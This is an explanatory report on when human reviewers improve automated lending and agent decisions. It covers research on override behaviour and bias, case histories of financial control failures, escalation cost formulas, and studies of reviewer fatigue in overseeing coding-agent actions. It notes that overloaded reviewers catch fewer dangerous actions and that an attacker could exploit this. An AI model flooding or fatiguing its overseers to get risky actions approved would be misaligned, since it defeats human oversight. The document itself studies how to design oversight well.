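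Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict one another. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends rejecting the electrician but lists his low debt and perfect repayment record among its main factors. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Evaluators whose approach differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but this didn't improve the joint decisions.

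According to Lu, the collaboration mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing defaults. A lender that counts only defaults would miss most of that benefit.

Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons helped those who had rich information about the applicant and hurt those who had little, according to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research. In a related experiment by Zhang and Lu, neither extensive information nor explanations alone let people improve on the machine, but the two together reduced the default rate. Reviewers need other facts to check an explanation against, so a lender that adds one to a bare approval screen might make its reviewers' decisions worse.

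All of Wang and colleagues' evaluators committed to a view before they saw the recommendation, which is the remedy for over-reliance suggested earlier, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed. Lu's summary of a purchasing experiment at a Chinese environmental technology firm offers a hint. Buyers who saw an AI's recommendations put in less effort, and costs eventually rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. A bank could try this by showing the agent's proposed income figure to a second reviewer but not to the underwriter who calculates it.

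### Do reviewers correct unfair recommendations?

A lender may want a human reviewer to prevent discrimination even if the reviewer adds nothing to profit. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do prevent it, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results.

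The banking half of the experiment imitated a loan. Applicants had earlier received a small sum, which tripled, and had chosen how much to send back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. The hiring half used an addition test instead.

A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told each AI-assisted group which model it had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

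The warning didn't stop the AI from influencing the professionals' decisions. Without AI, they had tended to favor women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals hardly followed the models. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more than the generic one. They relied on the AI too little to profit from its accuracy, and most would have earned more by always following its advice, whichever model they had. Even this limited reliance was enough for the AI's bias to affect their decisions.

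The stakes were small, with the bankers earning an average of €4.40, and the choices were simpler than real loans. The professionals also saw only the facts that the models used, so they had no soft information to add. The experiment is therefore a poor test of loan officers who interview applicants, though it better matches the work of reviewers who see a summary screen and a recommendation.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and more feedback on how decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

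Removing human reviewers may reduce bias or increase it. Lu's research summary reports that models trained on human decisions about small personal loans were less biased than the human evaluators, who favored women. This was true even without adjusting the models for fairness. But Indarte cites research on mortgages and other credit in which algorithmic lending could widen racial disparities. A lender therefore has to measure outcomes in its own pipeline before and after human review. If the invented lender's model approved 70% of men and 66% of women, and the figures after review were 71% and 63%, its reviewers would have doubled the gap, but a lender looking only at final approvals might blame the model.

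### When a reviewer is worth the time

The people who review offers at the invented lender have roughly the same information as the pricing model, so they have little basis for judging better than the model whether the electrician will repay. Phoning him about the second salary could give them a fact the model lacked and a specific reason to overrule it.

If the four reviewers spent 30 minutes on a call with each applicant, as the officers in Zhejiang did, they could handle 48 of the day's 2,000 offers, or 2.4%. Interviewing everyone also wouldn't pay. Counting each loan equally, Chen and colleagues estimate that the average officer contributes about 0.2% of the amount borrowed, or $21 on a $10,000 loan. The interview alone would cost $25, assuming a cost of $50 an hour. On a $100,000 loan, the same percentage would be worth $209. Results from Chinese business loans won't transfer exactly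 to American personal loans, but they suggest saving interviews for larger loans and for files containing something that needs explaining, such as a lawsuit or an odd pattern of deposits.

Reviewers also need an incentive to be right. A fee per approved loan gives them a reason to ignore what they hear on the phone, and a bonus that depends only on avoiding defaults gives them a reason to reject anyone unusual. Paying for both volume and quality seemed to help in Zhejiang, at some cost. Wrongful rejections are harder to include in pay, because the lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender willing to accept some losses could approve a small random sample of borderline rejections and track whether they repay.

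A person can also be useful without improving the decision. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it. For a lender, that might mean more applicants accepting offers, whether or not the offers suit them. Experiments of this kind exist for investment advice and credit, but the evidence from Zillow's home-buying offers is a case history with no comparison group.

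Soft information may become less reliable as applicants use AI too. In another experiment in Lu's summary, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with language models from none to 75%. When the share was between 15% and 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults didn't rise. When it reached 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators learned less from them. They put in less effort and became more cautious, yet they approved more loans that went bad and wrongly rejected at least as many good borrowers. A live conversation is harder to polish than a written statement, which is a reason for reviewers to spend their time calling applicants rather than reading their statements.

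## How have financial systems failed with and without human approval?

Financial firms have lost large sums both on actions that people approved and on actions that software took by itself. Courts and regulators have described several of these failures in enough detail to show which checks failed and why. Their records leave out the orders that traders canceled after reading a warning and the trades that software made without trouble, so the cases below show how each arrangement can fail but not how often. The cases also predate language-model agents.

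### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer set out to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth $7,684.40, and so created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two UK regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. One of them was the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices markets. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through each control:

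| Control | Who or what applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value shown on the order screen | Trader | Trader continued |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader | Trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| Hard limits | Software | Canceled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader | Trader released 291 orders worth $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Software | Rejected seven orders worth $7 billion |
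| Suspensions during trading | Software | Paused 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Live monitoring | Two teams | Neither warned the trader |
| Separate risk report | Trader | Trader canceled the order after $1.4 billion of sales |

The trader did check the order's value before sending it. But the price feed for the index was down, and the software had used a price of −1 instead. As a result, the value field showed −58,000,000 when it should have shown about $444 billion. Apart from the minus sign, that was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

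The trader then saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and 646 were soft. A single click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed all the soft ones. At two seconds per warning, reading all 711 would have taken 24 minutes. The most useful warning, about the total value of the order, was at the bottom. Because of the missing price, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

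The length of the list alone should have been a warning. A correct order of $58 million across 349 companies would have averaged about $166,000 per company, well below the soft limit of $50 million for each company's shares, so it probably would not have triggered any of the size warnings.

The final confirmation box then gave the number of orders and their combined value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK", probably without reading the figure, and clutter doesn't explain that mistake.

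The hard limits stopped 56% of the order's value, but Citigroup had set them badly. The main one capped each company's shares at $2 billion, and nothing capped the order as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had an overall cap since 2013, and the same cap in London would have canceled the whole order. The London firm added one 11 days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price moved by 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years.

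The people monitoring trades also failed to stop the order. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass them on. As markets fell, that desk called other traders and searched the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

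The trader found the mistake while using a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's work. The trader expected a position of about +$1.1 billion but saw −$800 million, growing quickly. This check worked because the trader compared an expected figure with one from another system, whereas the earlier check relied on a field that the missing price had corrupted. The trader canceled the order about 14 minutes after sales began. By then, a broad European share index had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million.

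The case is strong evidence against confirmation boxes, but it says little about independent review, because the same person entered and approved the order.

### Three people approved the Revlon payment

Citibank, another part of Citigroup, did use separate reviewers when it handled an interest payment for the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020. It meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full.

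The trial court's 2021 opinion describes a "six-eye" procedure in which one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. To pay the interest, staff had to process the loan as if Revlon were repaying it, while diverting the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required changing three fields on the screen. The person entering the payment changed one, and all three people believed that was enough. A warning showed that money would leave the bank, but not how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning looked normal.

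Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, only 4% get past both. If both have learned the same wrong rule, they miss the same errors, and 20% get through.

The payment was also hard to recover. Some lenders agreed to return a total of about $385 million, but others refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Bloomberg News' *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case* (2022) puts the disputed sum at $504 million. In February 2021, the trial court ruled that the lenders who refused could keep the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

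### Signing without reading

In the years around the 2008 financial crisis, some mortgage companies set up approvals that nobody could have carried out properly. In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, often with an affidavit in which an employee swears to know the facts of the debt. Employees who signed these affidavits without checking the facts became known as robosigners.

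*Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, describes how employees signed foreclosure documents at one of the largest mortgage companies. Some admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, which would allow 48 seconds for each if they did nothing else for eight hours, and many signers had other duties. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Notaries, who were supposed to watch them sign, stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, often without seeing the signer.

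The signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008, management responded by cutting the processing time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers were told by email to expect the day's documents at 9 a.m., return them by noon and set aside 30 minutes for the task. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign, which would have left less than 18 seconds for each.

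One middle manager at Wells Fargo then began a two-week trial in which she and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the work required. The backlog grew so quickly that senior managers noticed within days and ordered her to stop. U.S. Bank's managers had limited the number of alerts to match their staffing, but Wells Fargo's maintained the volume of affidavits by giving up review.

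The inspector general's staff interviewed 22 signers and examined 14 foreclosure files, and found that employees had signed the affidavits in all 14 without checking them. The sample was small and not statistical, and it does not show how many affidavits were wrong. Wells Fargo's managers and lawyers sat in on some of the interviews, which may have made employees less willing to talk.

More time doesn't guarantee more scrutiny either. A Bank of America manager spent two to three minutes on each document, about as long as the invented lender allows for an offer. According to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, she read the first paragraph and then looked for the place to sign. Another manager there signed 67,908 documents in two years, an average of 93 a day, including weekends.

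In 2011, the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Software and staff without law degrees had prepared the complaint. Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, found that, according to computer records, the lawyer responsible for approving the complaint had the file open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 a day, and sometimes as many as 1,000.

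The lawyer's four-second review comes close to proving rubber-stamping, though his 98.5% approval rate alone wouldn't, for the reasons given earlier. The firm argued that earlier checks made a long review unnecessary. Staff and software had already looked for bankruptcies, duplicate claims and missing data, and any red flags appeared on the lawyer's second screen. But he looked no further unless something caught his attention, and nobody at the firm had read the agreement that transferred Bock's debt to its client. McNulty accepted the automation but wrote that a "four-second scan" was not an acceptable review.

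In both businesses, borrowers bore much of the harm when documents went unread. Firms therefore had little financial reason to pay for careful reading, at least until regulators and courts intervened.

### Zillow cut back its reviewers, then raised its offers

The property website Zillow openly reduced human review in order to grow. In 2018, it began buying homes to renovate and resell, using software to help set its offers. At first, local real estate agents estimated each home's price, Zillow compared their figures with the software's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Zillow later minimized these steps to make offers faster. In November 2021, Zillow closed the home-buying business, announced 2,000 job cuts and wrote down the value of its homes by up to $569 million.

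Two things besides the missing reviewers went wrong at Zillow, so their absence may not fully explain the loss. One was the forecasting. Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later, and in early 2021 its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Its offers were too low at first, so it bought fewer homes than planned, although it later overpaid.

The other was a decision to buy more homes. Shareholders suing Zillow allege that it started a program called Project Ketchup to catch up with its competitors. Judge Zilly (2022), in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, summarizes their claim that the program raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% for part of that summer. The increases allegedly put offers well above the figures from both the software and Zillow's pricing analysts. A later order in the same case, *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (US District Court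 for the Western District of Washington, 2024), describes purchasing managers adding up to 7%. Zillow bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than double the second-quarter number.

By a rough calculation, the increases to offers could account for between about half and all of the loss, if the allegations are right. The 2024 order mentions a plan to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. An increase of 4% to 8% on a home at that price is $16,000 to $32,000, and the write-down averaged about $30,000 a home. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the increases, because they partly corrected offers that had been too low, and not every home necessarily received one.

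The extra purchases also made prices harder to forecast. Shareholders allege that Zillow cut what it paid renovation contractors, who then turned down work. Zillow had typically held homes sold in March 2021 for about 50 days, but by October the figure was 84. It therefore had to forecast prices further ahead, while interest and taxes accumulated. Zillow itself blamed its inability to predict prices accurately enough.

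More vetting might have helped with individual homes. Half of Zillow's published estimates for homes not on the market were off by more than 6.9%, and such errors don't cancel out when sellers can choose whether to accept. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $428,000 for one and $372,000 for the other. Its average offer is right, but only the first owner accepts, and Zillow overpays by $28,000. A local agent who noticed a leaking roof that the estimate had missed could have prevented that. The invented lender has the same problem, because applicants who compare loans will accept the ones it has priced too low.

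But a local agent had no special ability to predict the whole market, and she couldn't have stopped managers from adding 7% after she had finished. Her review might still have limited the loss, even if it caught nothing, because a team can vet only so many homes a week and that would have capped purchases.

The evidence about Project Ketchup comes from one side of a lawsuit. Hagens Berman (2024), the law firm representing the shareholders, reported that the judge had paused the case in November 2024 pending an appeal, so no trial had tested the claims by then.

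### Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Zillow's losses built up over months, which gave its managers time to reconsider, but Knight Capital had less than an hour. The firm handled about a tenth of US stock trading in 2012, and its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which begins with a mistake during a routine software update.

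In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old program on. Knight had also moved the function that signaled to the old program that an order was complete, and hadn't retested the program afterward. No second technician reviewed the update, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

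When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. This left Knight with roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, split between shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees with an error message that named the old program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterward to diagnose the problem.

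After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts. The firm had set a $2 million limit for that account but hadn't connected it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each one came from.

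Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the old program to run on those servers too. Knight had given them no procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

People couldn't have approved each trade, because the server averaged almost 1,500 trades a second. Even a thousand reviewers would each have had less than a second per trade. But a person could have approved the software update, which would have meant checking eight servers once. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event.

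### How one bad data field spreads into offers

A simple formula gives the loss from an automated error that repeats until someone stops it:

exposure = wrong actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action

Knight's software made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute for 45 minutes. Knight lost an average of about $115 on each trade, or roughly $460 million in total. Few of the trades would have looked alarming individually. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average, although the actual loss depended on how prices moved while Knight sold off its positions.

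The same formula applies when the software works correctly but receives bad data. In October 2011, ten months before its larger loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one desk was still using that data to generate the prices at which it offered to trade, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

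Suppose the invented lender sets each loan's interest rate by adding a margin to a market rate from a data feed. One morning the feed fails, and the software uses an old market rate that is two percentage points too low. The electrician is offered 9% instead of 11%, and so is every later applicant who should have been offered 11%. The applicants' own records contain no errors.

If the lender makes its 2,000 offers over a ten-hour day, about 3.3 wrong offers go out each minute. At up to $200 in lost first-year interest per accepted loan, as before, and with half the applicants accepting, the lender loses about $100 for every offer made. The total depends mainly on how soon someone notices:

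| How the lender discovers the error | Working minutes until stopped | Wrong offers | First-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares today's average rate with yesterday's | 30 | 100 | $10,000 |
| A supervisor reads the day's report | 600 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| An accountant finds it after 20 working days | 12,000 | 40,000 | $4,000,000 |

The actual losses would be larger, because the loans run for three years and cheap offers attract more borrowers.

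An approval gate would reduce this loss even if the reviewers noticed nothing. The lender's four reviewers can examine 480 offers a day, so if every offer needed their approval, the first day's loss would fall from $200,000 to $48,000. The other 1,520 applicants would have to wait, even if nothing was wrong.

A repeated error also gives reviewers many chances to spot it. If each review had a 1% chance of exposing the wrong market rate, the chance of nobody noticing it in all 480 reviews would be less than 1%. That assumes the reviews are independent, and the Revlon payment shows why they might not be. If the reviewers judge what rate is normal by the other offers they have seen that morning, 9% will look normal to all four.

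Bad data does far more damage when it reaches payments. Suppose the faulty field supplied the recipient's account number instead, and the lender paid out loans as fast as applicants accepted them. In 30 minutes, it would send 50 payments of $10,000 to the wrong account. That would put $500,000 at risk, 50 times the first-year loss from half an hour of mispriced offers.

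## What share of decisions should go to a person?

The invented lender should send an offer to a reviewer when the loss she would prevent, on average, is greater than the cost of the review. That cost includes her time and the business the lender loses when she blocks a sound offer. One review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

p is the chance that the offer is harmful, L is the loss if a harmful offer goes out, c is the cost of the review, and B is what a sound offer is worth to the lender. d now stands for the catch rate, and f is still the share of sound offers that the reviewer rejects.

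Suppose 1% of a lender's $10,000 loan offers are harmful. A harmful loan costs the lender $5,000 after recoveries, a sound loan earns it $200, a review costs $3, and reviewers reject 2% of sound offers. If reviewers catch half of the harmful offers, a review saves money on average when an offer's chance of being harmful exceeds 0.28%, and reviewing an average offer gains the lender about $18. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about 1.02%, and reviewing an average offer loses about 16 cents.

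False rejections matter almost as much. If reviewers rejected 10% of sound offers instead of 2%, the break-even chance at a 50% catch rate would rise from 0.28% to 0.9%.

The lender can also use the left side of the formula to rank its offers. A $50,000 loan with a 0.2% chance of harm should be reviewed before a $1,000 loan with a 2% chance, because its expected loss is five times as large. The ranking should also account for the catch rate, d. Even if a bad merge makes the electrician's payment very risky, d is close to zero at the payment gate, so the same review time would do more good at the record gate.

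*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a ranking of this kind on 25 pairings of a human reader with a task, with capacity to review between 5% and 50% of cases. One score predicted how the reader's likely answer would change the decision and what that change would be worth. A simpler score included the stakes but nothing about the reader. The first score did better at every capacity level under one set of rewards, and did better or tied at most levels under another. It had no consistent advantage under a third set, which served as a negative control.

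### When more review catches less

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but four people who review 2,000 offers in a day can't examine them as closely as they could 200. The table uses invented figures. The lender's software ranks the day's 2,000 offers by risk, 20 of them are harmful, and the catch rate falls by 2.5 percentage points for every extra 100 reviews. The last column counts $5,000 for each harmful offer caught and subtracts the cost of false rejections, but leaves out wages because every row has the same four reviewers.

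| Offers reviewed | Harmful offers among them | Catch rate | Harmful offers caught | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 200 | 12 (60%) | 75% | 9.0 | $44,000 |
| Riskiest 500 | 16 (80%) | 67.5% | 10.8 | $52,000 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 18.4 (92%) | 55% | 10.1 | $47,000 |
| All 2,000 | 20 (100%) | 30% | 6.0 | $22,000 |

If a person reviews every decision, they see all 20 harmful offers but miss 14 of them. The lender does best when it escalates 25% of decisions to a person.

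Reviewing a 501st offer prevents an average loss of about $16, because offers just past the first 500 have about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. But it also slightly lowers the catch rate for the 16 harmful offers already in the pile, which costs the lender about $20. That loss comes from missed errors on other loans, so it doesn't appear in the budget for reviewers.

A manager who ignored the $20 could send far too many offers to review. Suppose he measured a catch rate of 67.5% at 500 reviews and assumed it would hold at any volume. With wages already paid, he would calculate that a review breaks even when the chance of harm is about 0.12%. Even the safest 1,000 offers are harmful 0.16% of the time, so he would send everything to review and lose more than half of the saving. If he included the $20, the break-even chance would be about 0.7%, and he would stop at 500 reviews.

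*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends a similar charge for each question when several agents share one person. The charge leads agents to search more and ask less when that person is busy. In the model, the person's answers are always correct, so the charge covers only delay, like the congestion cost described earlier. At the lender, it would also have to cover weaker scrutiny.

The best share depends on both assumptions behind the table. If the catch rate fell only half as fast, reviewing 1,000 offers would catch 12.4 harmful ones and beat the other three options. The ranking matters even more. If the software's risk scores did not predict harm, the "riskiest" 500 offers would contain only five harmful ones, and reviewers would catch about three. Reviewing 1,000 offers would then be the best of the four options, saving about $24,000 a day compared with $15,000 for 500. Reviewing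 every offer would catch the most harmful ones, six, but would save slightly less because reviewers would turn away more sound offers. A lender therefore has to show that its software can find the risky offers before reducing the number that people review.

A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what share of its decisions a person should review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. The first needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the second needed only 29.6%. The most likely explanation is that the second system gave better signals of when it was wrong.

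Extra review can also do harm when reviewers aren't tired. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security software that detects 98.4% of attacks on its own and analysts who recognize 90% of the real attacks they are shown. When the analysts had time for only 12% of the alerts, the combined system detected 97.1% of attacks. When they reviewed every alert, it detected only 88.5%, because they dismissed a tenth of the real attacks the software had found, but the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. The lender would face the same trade-off if it asked reviewers to release offers that its software had blocked. If reviewers can only block offers, missing a harmful one has the same result as not reviewing it.

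### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea of a declining catch rate to AI agents. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately favored hard cases. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval, and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Any action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability followed this curve:

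reliability = the larger of 20% and 100% − 2% × (reviews beyond C)

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. Turan tried three values of C and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those the software allowed and those the reviewer missed.

| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
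|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases, but this follows from the assumed reliability curve, as Turan acknowledges. With C at 25, the reviewer's reliability reaches its 20% floor at the 65th action and stays there for the remaining 60. If reliability never fell, sending more actions to the reviewer could only catch more of the dangerous ones. No real person took part. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers started far below 100% and fell by 12 points, compared with 80 points in the assumed curve.

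A bank shouldn't adopt the 64% to 72% escalation rate from Turan's study either. About two-thirds of the actions in that study needed approval or blocking, so a good rule had to escalate many of them. Only 1% of the hypothetical lender's offers are harmful, and its best escalation rate in the earlier example was 25%.

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky. A language model labeled the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. These figures measure how much a model's answers vary with its instructions, and human reviewers might agree more or less.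 They still suggest that a catch rate depends partly on who decides what counts as harmful.

A reviewer's fatigue is a security problem as well, because someone with bad intentions could exploit it.

### Learning when to defer

Turan credits the ideas in the simulation to earlier research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the field back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues added the person's own strengths and weaknesses to the calculation. In its basic form, the rule is to defer a case when

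chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the software is right

This rule treats all mistakes as equally costly and human time as free and unlimited. Even for a $20 refund, it would send the case to a person who is 97% likely to be right rather than to software that is 96% likely to be right. If one reviewer were more accurate than the software and all the other reviewers on every case, it would send her the entire workload.

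In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues present DeCCaF, a method meant to fix these problems for fraud teams. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. An optimizer then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so that the team makes the fewest costly mistakes without exceeding anyone's daily limit. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision per case, which is what most firms have.

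Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, based on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and each flagged case then went to one of nine simulated analysts or a classifier. The six test scenarios varied the alert rate and the weight given to each type of error. In one scenario, where missing a fraud counted as much as wrongly rejecting about 17.5 honest applicants, letting the classifier decide every flagged case produced errors equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds per 100 cases. Assigning cases at random to the analysts and the classifier cut this to 4.0, and DeCCaF cut it to 3.4. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average, although in one of the six scenarios it did no better than random assignment.

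These results suggest that a lender can get more from the same number of reviews by matching cases to reviewers' strengths, such as reading tax returns or spotting forged pay slips. But DeCCaF doesn't address how many cases people should see. In the main tests, the classifier and each analyst received a tenth of the cases, so 90% went to people by design. The simulated analysts never tired. In the scenario above, they rejected about 28% of the honest applicants they reviewed, far more than the 2% assumed earlier.

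FALCON adds the tiring. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person's accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here n is the number of cases she has handled, m is the point of steepest decline, and k sets how sudden the decline is. Only cases sent to her increase n, so each one makes her slightly less useful for later cases. FALCON learns by trial and error when a case justifies that loss. A firm sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that go to a person, and FALCON decides which ones to send and when. Early in a session, it might send her a moderately difficult case that it would not send her two hours later.

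Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, none involving finance: everyday objects, slides of colon tissue, microscope images of bone, and photographs labeled by emotion. They averaged accuracy over every split of the work between person and software, from all-human to all-AI. On the everyday objects, FALCON scored 74.0%, and the best of four earlier methods scored 71.0%. FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets.

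FALCON's lead was larger when the simulated person tired faster. In a further test on the everyday objects, it was 0.8 points when she stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 when she tired normally and 5.0 when she tired quickly. This is consistent with FALCON's advantage coming from anticipating fatigue. When she hardly tired, dividing the work between her and the software was no better than giving it all to one of them.

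Every person in these tests was simulated, but Zhang and colleagues checked their curve against a 1997 study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still beat the other methods when the simulated person followed that pattern. The researchers assumed that every case was equally tiring and that nobody recovered during a session. The study of Swedish nurses described earlier found no sign of decision fatigue, which is a reason to check that a lender's reviewers follow such a curve before building one into its software.

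Mou and colleagues' software tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right, so it doesn't have to assume a fatigue curve. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated people, this worked better than a method that ignored time. They also point to real changes in accuracy that a simple fatigue curve would describe badly. In a study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. This means they raised more false alarms, so the equivalent for a lender would be a rise in f rather than a fall in d.

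Lenders face a difficulty because the software needs prompt feedback on whether a reviewer was right. An arithmetic mistake might be found the same afternoon, but an unwise loan takes a year to go bad, and by then information about the reviewer's state of mind that morning is no longer useful.

The mix of cases can change a reviewer's accuracy even if she never tires. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people sort images of galaxies that software had passed to them. They correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when only a tenth of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine-tenths were. Their accuracy didn't decline over the session. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a more even mix, so after a long run of identical answers they begin to doubt themselves and switch.

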